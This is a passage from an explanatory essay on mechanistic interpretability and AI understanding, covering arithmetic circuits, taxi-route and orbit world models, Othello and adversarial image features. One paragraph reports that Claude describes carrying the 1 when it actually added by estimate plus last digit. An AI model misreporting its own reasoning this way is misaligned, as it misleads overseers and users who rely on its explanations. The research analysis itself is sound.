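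cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

and adds up these scores for several values of *k*. The right answer scores 1 on every circle, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

A clock shows why several circles help. Take 8 + 6 with *p* = 12. On an ordinary clock face, where *k* = 1, 8 is at 240 degrees. Turning another 180 degrees goes past the top and stops at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. But the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, so the right answer has only a small lead, and a little noise in the network could erase it. With *k* = 5, each step of 1 covers 150 degrees, so neighbouring numbers end up far apart. Adding a circle with *k* = 3 gives these scores:

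| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The circle with *k* = 3 puts 2, 6 and 10 at the same point, but the other two circles separate them. The totals are this neat because these values of *k* suit the number 12. The real network used *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

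Interventions support this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five values of *k* from the network's output, its predictions became much worse. When they kept only those five, the usual measure of error fell by 70 per cent, apparently because the rest was noise.

The network adds by trigonometry, which people do not do, but the procedure is compact. A few circles replace thousands of memorised answers and give the right result for sums that were not in the training data. This fits what *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) calls "principled understanding", in which a model stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. But the network learned only to add. Nobody trained it to compare two numbers or to say what a sum is for, so it has hardly any cluster of related abilities to compare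 with a person's.

Networks can learn different mechanisms for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites other researchers' finding that a change in training settings can give a small network a qualitatively different way to do modular addition. As its title indicates, the paper itself argues that a single algorithm, described abstractly enough, covers these variants.

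### An estimate and a last digit

A chatbot adds numbers with a network trained on all kinds of text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers 36 + 59. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes the technique and the result. Lindsey's team trained a second network to imitate the model's computation, using units that are mostly inactive and tend to represent one thing each. They then calculated how much each active unit contributes to later ones and drew a diagram of the connections that matter most. The diagram is approximate, and whatever the second network fails to imitate goes into error terms that nobody can interpret.

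The diagram for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One uses stored associations between sums and their answers to estimate that the result is about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the result ends in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so if the last digit is right, any estimate that is off by less than 5 gives the exact answer.

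In the schoolbook method, carrying the 1 from the ones column makes the tens digit 9 instead of 8. Claude's method has no carrying step and gets the 9 from its estimate of the sum, so one would expect partly different mistakes. A child who forgets to carry answers 85, which is ten too low. Claude would also miss by ten if its estimate were bad enough, but its answer could be too high or too low, and it could make this mistake even on sums like 32 + 54, which need no carrying. A single wrong answer of 85 would not be enough to identify the method, but a count of errors over many sums could be.

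### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined single neurons in four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they ran the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, saved one component's activity, and put it into the run on 226 − 68. If the swap made 158 less likely and 38 more likely, the component mattered.

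A few components carry the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. From about the middle layer on, the parts of each layer that process each position separately build up the answer there. When the researchers held the rest of the model at its average activity, this circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems that the full model gets right. That figure is for the whole circuit, so it does not measure how much of the performance the heuristics inside it explain.

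The heuristics appear in individual neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, are enough for good performance, and most respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range a little more likely. Others respond when the first number is even. Several patterns fit 226 − 68, and 158 becomes the most likely answer because the neurons for each pattern raise its probability slightly. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons into types like these.

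Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the type's pattern, and by less on other problems. Accuracy stayed above zero partly because the remaining heuristics still supported the right answer. Surprisingly, when no neurons were switched off, the problems the model got wrong had more matching heuristics on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. Some neurons also stayed inactive on problems that fit their pattern.

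Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table. The heuristics also do not seem to be left over from an early stage of learning. Pythia-6.9B's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, and the heuristics already accounted for most of the arithmetic in the earliest copy that could do it well.

The evidence has two weak points. First, Nikankin and colleagues defined the types by patterns that people can recognise, and they assigned a neuron to a type if somewhat more than 60 per cent of the relevant problems matched the pattern. Second, Llama3-8B processes 226 as a single token, while carrying depends on separate digits. The researchers accept that a model that processes one digit at a time might add differently.

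### One calculator for numbers and months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the model above, works out which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier research had suggested a different method. It had shown that language models represent the months in a circle, with December next to January, so a model might have been expected to answer by moving round the circle, much as Nanda's network does.

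They showed this by copying the relevant part of the model's internal state from one prompt to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, whatever the question was. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The model is evidently working with a number at that point. The circle of months appears only several layers after the addition, where the model forms its answer.

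Twenty-eight neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of its total, do most of that layer's adding. The same neurons add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the other neurons of this type in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

These neurons also work with circles that wrap round at 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. These sizes suit decimal numbers and don't match the 12 months or 7 days. On the circle of 5, the number 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19. The circle of 2 rules out 9 and 19 because they are odd, and the circle of 20 separates 14 from 4. The circle of 100 could in principle distinguish all these numbers alone, but neighbouring numbers are so close together on it that the result would be imprecise without the smaller circles. When Feucht and colleagues switched off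 only the two neurons that deal with odd and even, the model shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

Many of the neurons combine the two numbers by multiplying responses to them. One neuron, for instance, has an input that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and another that responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The neuron multiplies these responses, so it reacts to the combination and pushes the state towards a certain point on the circle of 5. The pushes from all the neurons for that circle together point to the right position.

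The model is weak at converting sums back to months. It answered every question correctly when the result fell within the same year, but only 55 per cent when the result ran past December. For "twenty months after October", which the model gets wrong, the copied state can still yield the correct sum, 30. This happened in 63 per cent of such interventions. The model apparently reached 30 and then failed to turn it into June. It was also poor at sums that ask for the remainder explicitly, such as (8 + 6) mod 12, which need the same conversion.

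Feucht and colleagues did not trace how the model converts 14 to February, and they cannot explain why its numbering of weekdays seems to start in an odd place. They do not assume that other models work this way.

Two groups studied nearly the same model, and one found a bag of heuristics while the other found a calculator. They disagree partly about the mechanism itself. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied four operations across many layers, regard the circles as only part of it. But the groups also describe the same components differently. A neuron that is active for odd sums can be described as a heuristic on its own, or as a component of the circle of 2 when considered with other neurons. This is the mismatch in detail that Bechtel and Mundale warned about.

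### How people add, and how they explain it

Comparing these mechanisms with the schoolbook method is fair only if people often use that method themselves. In the 1980s the psychologist Robert Siegler asked young children, after each small sum, how they had solved it. Earlier researchers had averaged solution times and concluded that children of this age count up from the larger number. Siegler found that they did so only some of the time. They also recalled answers, counted from 1, broke a sum into easier ones, or guessed, and a single child would use several of these methods.

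Adults seem to combine estimation with exact recall. In 1991, Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who accepted that 2 + 2 = 5 but immediately rejected 2 + 2 = 9. He had lost the exact fact but kept a sense of roughly how large the answer should be. Dehaene argued that people have one system for approximate quantity and another, tied to language, for memorised arithmetic facts. Claude does something quite similar with 36 + 59, where one path supplies a rough size and the other an exact fact about digits.

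When asked how it got 95, Claude says that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Queloz and Beckmann point out that this method is sound but is not the one Claude used. Claude probably gives this explanation because its training text contains many explanations that use carrying, and a model can learn to produce them without adding that way itself.

People also misreport their reasons. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory rather than by observing their own minds. Siegler and Elsbeth Stern later found something similar in arithmetic. Most of the children they studied began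 to skip the calculation in problems such as 18 + 5 − 5 before they could report doing so. At that stage they said they had calculated, although they had answered too fast to have done so.

A false explanation is therefore not alien in itself. Still, a person who adds on paper can usually report carrying the 1 because she did carry it, and a teacher can find her mistake by listening to her. Claude's explanation wouldn't help a teacher find a mistake in this case, because it would be the same whether the estimate was good or bad. The fairest human comparison is probably quick mental arithmetic. If Claude wrote the sum out column by column before answering, the digits it had already written would influence the next ones, and its description could well be accurate.

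### Same kind or different kind

The tests for a shared kind give a mixed result for addition. Some abilities occur together in language models for the same sort of reason as in people. Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism for sums, months and hours, so damaging that mechanism affects all three, as one would expect in a person who had lost the ability to add. But the model is much better at working out which month is six months after August than at finding (8 + 6) mod 12. A person who can do the first can normally learn to do the second in a minute or two, once someone explains what "mod" means.

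Reaching 30 correctly and then so often failing to subtract 12 twice seems unlike the mistakes people make. People may also find it harder to count past December, so that difficulty can't be called a difference without a study that gives them the same questions. If Claude turned out to make errors of ten in either direction, that would be another difference.

Dehaene's division of human arithmetic into rough size and exact fact is a good guide to Claude's two paths, but classroom practice is not. A teacher can usefully tell a child who answers 85 to check their carrying, but neither of Claude's paths involves carrying. If a pupil explains a method correctly, an examiner can reasonably expect the pupil to use that method, but has little basis for expecting the same of Claude.

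Language models add numbers using different steps from people, sometimes very different ones, but addition alone is weak evidence for a different kind of understanding. People also use a mixture of methods, and some of these resemble the models'.

### When heuristics add up to a method

A system that uses heuristics might still have a compact model of addition. A table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would have 10,000 entries. If Claude's approach to 36 + 59 works in general, it replaces this table with 100 facts about last digits and a rough estimate. As long as the estimate stays within 5 of the correct sum, there are no exceptions to list. On the measure Wilkenfeld uses, this description is much shorter than the table and just as accurate.

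The last-digit rule also holds for a reason, since the final digit of a sum depends only on the final digits of the numbers being added. By contrast, the word "not" in the test that BERT seemed to pass was associated with the right answer only because of how people had written the questions. Engineers sometimes design computer arithmetic on a principle similar to the last-digit rule, storing a number as its remainders after division by, say, 3, 5 and 7. Many numbers share any one of these remainders, but the three together identify any whole number from 0 to 104. A set of heuristics that together give an exact answer in this way seems to count as a compact model within its range, since it captures what depends on what and many cases can be worked out from it.

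The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe has a weaker claim to count as understanding. It involves thousands of neurons for each operation, some of them unreliable, and the model still makes mistakes, so both the rules and the list of exceptions are longer. The range of numbers a method can handle also matters. The schoolbook method works for numbers of any length, but the largest circle that Feucht and colleagues identified wraps round at 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on it. The model sometimes answered 114 when it should have answered 14.

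Queloz and Beckmann describe a tempting mistake they call the "heuristic exclusion fallacy". Someone finds that a model's answers depend partly on a simple heuristic that would be unreliable by itself, and concludes that the answers do not come from anything reliable, so the model does not understand. But the heuristic may be one part of a reliable method. The rule "the answer ends in 5" is not enough to add 36 and 59, but combined with an estimate of 92, it gives the correct answer, 95.

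The same inference is often reasonable about people. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a pupil who adds whenever a problem contains the word "more". If Ann has 12 marbles, 5 more than Bob, the pupil says Bob has 17. Nothing else in the pupil's method corrects this error, so a teacher is right to doubt that the pupil understands the problem.

Exposing the fallacy does not show that a model understands. Otherwise, one could defend any set of tricks by calling it a coalition. Anyone who claims that a model understands has to show that its parts make up for one another's gaps, including on cases unlike the ones in training. Claude's two paths meet the first requirement as a matter of arithmetic if the estimate is close enough, but tracing one sum doesn't show how often it is.

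Getting sums right is also only part of understanding addition. A child who understands it knows that 36 + 59 must equal 59 + 36, that subtraction undoes addition, and that some problems require adding even when they aren't worded as sums. The months experiment comes closest to testing this understanding, because the model adds to answer such a problem.

### Newer models

All of these systems are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Nanda's network had a single layer. GPT-J, the oldest model that Nikankin and colleagues studied, dates from 2021, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Llama models date from 2024. Even the 2026 study of months used one of those Llama models. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as an open problem.

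Queloz and Beckmann treat the small models as proof of what such networks can learn, and give reasons to expect more general procedures in larger ones. One reason is that a large network has room to develop circuits for rare tasks, while a small network's limited capacity goes mostly to common ones. This justifies looking for better addition circuits in newer models, but only a trace could show that they are there. If a newer model writes out its working before answering, the trace would have to cover the written digits as well as the inner states. It might find that the model writes out the schoolbook method but still uses circular representations of numbers to add individual digits, such as 6 and 9.

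## What models of taxi routes and planetary orbits learned

A street map and the law of gravity are both compact explanatory models. The map determines which routes through a city are possible, and the law determines a planet's path from a few starting values. Researchers can train a network only to predict routes or orbits and then check whether it has learned the map or the law. Papers on the subject usually call such a learned model a "world model".

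### Predicting a taxi's next turn

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on routes through Manhattan, using records of real taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route began with codes for its origin and destination, followed by the turns as compass directions, such as "N NW NE". The networks learned to predict the next turn from these sequences alone.

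One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with street lengths randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets. All three did well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was almost always a legal turn, and 97 per cent of the first network's routes were the shortest, although none of the tested pairs of origin and destination had appeared in training.

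However, the share of legal turns is a weak test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

They therefore looked at longer stretches of route. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination allow the same continuations. The network trained on random walks treated such pairs alike about half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes about a tenth of the time.

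The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route would not fit without one. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross others. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, they got a map much closer to the real one, so occasional slips did not explain the false streets.

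The networks did worst when they had to handle detours. The researchers sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with another legal turn, so that it had to find a new route. When they did this at only 1 per cent of turns, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes less than 70 per cent of the time, down from 99 per cent. The network trained on random walks did much better, but only about half its routes were valid when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely.

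Vafa and colleagues concluded that their networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In an interview for Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa said the model "didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan".

### The map inside the network

A driver with a perfect map will still try an impossible turn if she is wrong about where she is. The strange map came from the network's routes, so its errors could reflect either a bad map inside the network or a bad record of the taxi's position.

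Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network to find out which. They computed a feature for each intersection by averaging the network's inner states when the taxi was there and subtracting the overall average. They could then use these features to read the taxi's position from the network, and the reading was right at least nine times out of ten for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

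An intervention showed that the network uses these features. Suppose the taxi is just north of its destination and should go south. The researchers subtracted the feature for its intersection and added the feature for one just west of the destination. If the network relies on the feature, it should now choose east. In 93 per cent of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that suited the new position. It never did so without the change, and did so in 8 per cent of trials when the researchers used random intersections instead.

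The network also has information about how the streets connect. The researchers inserted the feature for an intersection and followed it with a turn. For 77 per cent of the streets they tested, the feature that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection, out of more than 4,500 intersections.

A separate part of the network's inner state, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, tracks the direction of the destination. When they removed it, almost all turns were still legal, but the network reached its destination on 23 per cent of the longest trips, down from 94 per cent.

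The illegal turns arise because the features for thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the network's inner state. The feature for the taxi's true position is normally the strongest, but it can weaken when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination. The feature for another intersection may then be the strongest, and the network outputs a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true position.

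The test that produced the strange map put the network in this situation unusually often. The test's origins and destinations were typically 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training. States in which the taxi had made at least 60 turns and still had at least 20 to go were about fifty times as common in the test as in ordinary rides. They made up 5 per cent of the test's states but accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal turns.

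To check this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the feature for the true position after every turn. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. With frequent detours, the share of successful trips rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, so a weak position signal probably isn't the only cause of those failures.

Only the network trained on random walks has a faithful map. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measures to the other two:

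| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered | Rides without an illegal turn | Detour trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The original conclusion therefore seems right for the two networks trained on shortest routes. They have a working goal compass but little of the map. The table does not completely rule out a hidden map, because a network that had features for intersections but often activated the wrong one could also score badly on identifying them. But the two networks score badly on streets too, and they fail almost every trip with detours. Training on shortest routes probably did little to teach them the rest of the map, because such routes never include a wrong turn.

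The amount and style of training also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a much smaller network, with the same number of layers as the large one, trained on six passes through the random walks instead of one. Beckmann and colleagues tested a network of this design, and it completed 77.5 per cent of detour trips. Its map was about as good as the large network's, but it mistook the taxi's position a third as often.

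### Predicting orbits

The orbit experiment tested whether a network can get from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated millions of solar systems and trained a network to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for new solar systems had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all the variation in the planets' positions.

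The researchers then tested the network's inductive bias, which is how a learner goes beyond its examples. Any small set of examples fits many rules, so every learner has to favour some rules over others. A physicist who sees a few values of an unfamiliar quantity will probably try rules based on mass, distance and velocity. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should favour similar rules. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has five steps:

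1. Choose the explanatory model to look for and list what it counts as the state of the system. For orbits, these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. The orbit test used 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
3. Retrain a fresh copy of the network on each task.
4. Give every copy new orbits, and check whether it gives similar answers for similar states and different answers for different states.
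5. Compare the results with those of an "oracle", a learner that receives the true state directly.

The calculation is simplest when there is a limited number of states and every answer is yes or no. Let *s*(*x*) be the state that a sequence *x* leads to, and *m*(*x*) the retrained network's answer. The probe then estimates two probabilities:

P(*m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*) given that *s*(*x*) = *s*(*y*))

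P(*m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*y*) given that *s*(*x*) ≠ *s*(*y*))

Both are necessary because a network that always answered yes would treat identical states alike but would never tell different states apart.

The orbit network did badly on the version of the probe for numerical answers. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

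Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the network could learn to predict force. Newton's law says that the force between a planet of mass *m*₁ and a star of mass *m*₂ at distance *r* is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *G* is a constant. Doubling either mass doubles the force, and doubling the distance cuts it to a quarter. The researchers retrained the network on the correct forces at 1 per cent of the points in our own solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then retrained it on 10,000 simulated solar systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems, the program found

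*F* ∝ (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂)

According to this formula, a heavier star pulls less strongly and the planet's mass makes no difference. For another sample, the program found *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out both the star's mass and the distance. Five samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. The same search found the correct law when the researchers applied it to the oracle's answers.

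Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it made up a new law for each sample. But the search returns a formula even when the answers fit no simple rule, so a formula alone doesn't show that the network follows it as a law. The planets in the simulation have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so if *m*₁ is in solar masses, one of the formulas, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), is practically constant at 0.54. The search had found almost no pattern, which is poor evidence for an alien theory of gravity.

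### Was the physics missing or hidden?

A model can sometimes predict an orbit accurately without the right law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of an object on a circular orbit of radius 1. A force that grows with distance, like a spring's, can keep the object on the same path at the same speed as a force that weakens with the square of the distance. To tell the two forces apart, one could release the object at rest from a distance of 2, where the spring-like force would be eight times as strong. The simulated solar systems had orbits of many sizes, so that data did favour one law. But a network could still predict each orbit from that orbit's earlier points without finding what the orbits have in common.

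In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the format of the original network's data. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, so at the start of training nothing linked a position to the one next to it. Even after training, its representations of these symbols matched the true coordinates only roughly (*R*² = 0.86). A network that represents distances badly will have trouble computing a force that depends on distance.

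In their own experiments, which used simpler orbits, Liu and colleagues gave the network ordinary numbers instead of symbols. They added small random errors to past positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with its own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions it could use. Newtonian mechanics needs only two, because for a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

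Without the last term, the planet would continue in a straight line. Gravity supplies the acceleration that bends its path.

When the network could use only two positions, the researchers could read the force from its inner state almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.999) and the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 positions, they could read the ellipse better (0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The network apparently learned something like Newton's method from a short history and something like Kepler's from a long one. The Keplerian version also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to small errors than a force computed from two.

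This is weaker evidence for a grasp of Newton's law than it may seem. The equation above implies that any network that predicts accurately from two positions must compute something close to the acceleration. The central mass was also the same in every simulation, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. And the fact that a force can be read from the network's inner state does not show that the network uses it.

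*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the test's retraining damages the knowledge it is supposed to measure. The researchers repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted only a simple linear readout to its inner state. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the readout's correlation with the true force was 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear readout from the raw coordinates. When they retrained the whole network, as in the original test, the correlation was 0.05. Retraining had weakened the inner activity that tracked speed and distance. The retraining data contained stars of only one mass, so it covered a much narrower range than the original training data.

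Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks on simulations of a supernova, which the networks predicted badly. They could read almost nothing about energy from the unchanged networks, yet a retrained one gave fairly accurate answers, presumably because it had learned the task during the test.

A search for a formula to fit their readout of force produced a 1/*r*² term plus a leftover term that depended on distance and the star's mass, so the readout was not quite Newton's law either. A correlation of 0.91 also doesn't rule out a wrong law, because any quantity that falls steeply with distance will correlate with 1/*r*².

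The network probably contains some information about force, but this doesn't fully answer the original objection. The inductive bias probe tests whether a network uses what it has learned when it is trained on a new task. A person who understands gravity doesn't lose the concept of distance after seeing a few examples with the same star. Anyone who plans to retrain a network for a new scientific task has reason to worry if retraining erases the relevant knowledge.

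### A board inside an Othello network

Researchers had a similar dispute about Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on game transcripts to make legal moves, and found a representation of the board in its inner state. When they changed this representation, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. Another group later argued that the network works out the state of the board with a bag of heuristics, much like the one Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic.

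Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe to networks trained on 20 million Othello games. They gave each board a random yes-or-no label and retrained the networks on a few examples. Two orders of play that lead to the same board should then get the same answer. On this test, where 1 is perfect, a network of the kind behind language models scored 0.70, while an untrained network given the same examples scored 0.71. The trained network scored 0.62 at telling different boards apart, and the untrained one scored 0.84.

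They also retrained a network to reproduce the whole board. The boards it produced often had some squares wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. In their words, the network recovered "enough of" the board to calculate those moves. This is compatible with Li's result, because a representation can guide the next move without strongly influencing how the network learns a new task.

Training data mattered for Othello, as it did for the taxi. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues tested an Othello network trained on championship games. When two openings led to the same board, the network usually treated them as different, and it failed as soon as the researchers forced unexpected moves on it. A network trained on synthetic games passed both tests. Championship games, like shortest routes, leave out most of the situations that a learner would need to see.

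### Missing, misused or different

The networks trained on shortest routes are the clearest case of a missing model. A person who knew so little of the map would not count as understanding Manhattan's streets, and a proponent of the one-concept view can say the same of the networks. Still, the networks find the shortest route between new pairs of points almost every time, and nobody has explained how they do it with so little of the map. Finding a compact procedure behind this success could support the different-kind view. At present, the collapse in their performance after a few detours suggests that they use something closer to a collection of heuristics that work only on routes like those in training.

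The random-walk network has a good map but sometimes uses it badly. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that more training on long trips would help, whereas a network without a map would have to learn one first. Queloz and Beckmann warn more generally that poor performance can hide sound procedures when other signals in a network outweigh them. It is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a network lacks a good model or has one and uses it badly. When Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 puzzles about who sits where, it solved every fully specified one. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further statements were possible. Without examining GPT-4's internals, it is hard to say whether it had no consistent model of the seats or had one and failed to use it.

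The orbit network falls between these cases because its information about force is partial and easily lost. Nothing found in it so far suggests a different kind of understanding. The network that Liu's group trained on long histories has Kepler's model, which people would recognise, and on Kitcher's view that model differs from Newton's only in being less deep.

The best evidence for a difference of kind comes, surprisingly, from the network with the faithful map. When Beckmann and colleagues moved the destination farther away and changed nothing else, the signal for the taxi's current position weakened in 87 per cent of cases. They do not know why. A person's sense of where she is does not normally depend on how far she has to go.

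The network also groups intersections mainly by which turns are legal there, and only weakly by how close they are on the map. It can treat two intersections on opposite sides of the city as the same if they have the same legal turns. This often does no harm, because the turn it chooses is legal at both. A lost pedestrian seems more likely to confuse two neighbouring corners.

On the tests for a shared kind, the network and a person have much the same map but seem to lose their place under different conditions. Sighted people are a poor comparison, though, because they can see the street, which the network cannot. A fairer test would have people who know Manhattan follow a long list of turns with their eyes closed and then say which turns are possible next.

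## Image patterns that guide machines but not people

The taxi and orbit networks had to find structures that people already know, a street map and a law of motion. Networks that classify photographs may also rely on patterns that people cannot see. The first sign of this was that they mislabelled slightly altered pictures, which researchers call adversarial examples. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a panda photograph so little that people saw no difference, but a network then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. Many researchers at first assumed that the networks had learned random noise in their training photographs.

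### Training on the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the alterations change patterns that really do help to tell one animal from another. They use "feature" for any number that can be computed from an image, such as how furry it looks. Suppose the label *y* is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and *f*(*x*) is the value of a feature for the image *x*. The feature is useful if the average of

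*y* · *f*(*x*)

is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an opponent has made the most damaging small change to every image. Say the average is 1 for floppy ears and 0.05 for some faint pattern, and small changes can lower either by 0.1. The ears still point to the right animal, with an average of 0.9, but the faint pattern now points to the wrong one, with −0.05. It is a useful but non-robust feature.

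To test whether such features exist in real photographs, the researchers trained a network on correctly labelled images. They then picked a new class for each image, altered the pixels slightly until the network chose that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the altered images looked like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a second network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

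There were two versions of the experiment. In one, the new classes were random. In the other, each class became the next one on the list, so every cat became a deer. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a set of animal photographs from the much larger ImageNet collection. The second network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was well above the 10 per cent that guessing would give on CIFAR-10:

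| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with each class shifted to the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted version is more striking because a network that learned from what people can see would have called ordinary cats deer. On CIFAR-10, the second network gave the shifted label 16.2 per cent of the time and the correct one 43.7 per cent. When the researchers made the alterations with a network trained to resist such attacks, the result reversed, and the second network gave the shifted label 65.5 per cent of the time and the correct one 5.8 per cent.

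Random noise in the first set of photographs would not have helped the second network classify new ones, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict what the photographs show. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well. The idea that machines use real regularities that people cannot see comes from this work.

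### Objections to the experiment

In the version with random labels, the alterations might have contained faint traces of cues that people do use. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a very simple classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on the random version, so such traces explain part of that result. The shifted version is better evidence, because after training on it the classifier reached only 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing.

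Another critic, Eric Wallace, argued that the second network simply inherited the first one's knowledge through the new labels. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team more or less agreed. They replied that if the first network passed on knowledge that works on ordinary photographs, the alterations must have carried useful features, as they had claimed.

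Some adversarial examples do not work this way. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed alterations that fool one network but not others, and a new network trained on the altered images does not learn to classify ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) similarly distinguishes alterations that use features of the data from those that exploit a flaw in one network. A single bizarre mistake is therefore not evidence of a hidden regularity in the data.

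The useful patterns may also be less foreign than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that responded strongly to a few pixels of whisker would be easy to fool, even though it would be using a feature that people also recognise.

### Texture before shape

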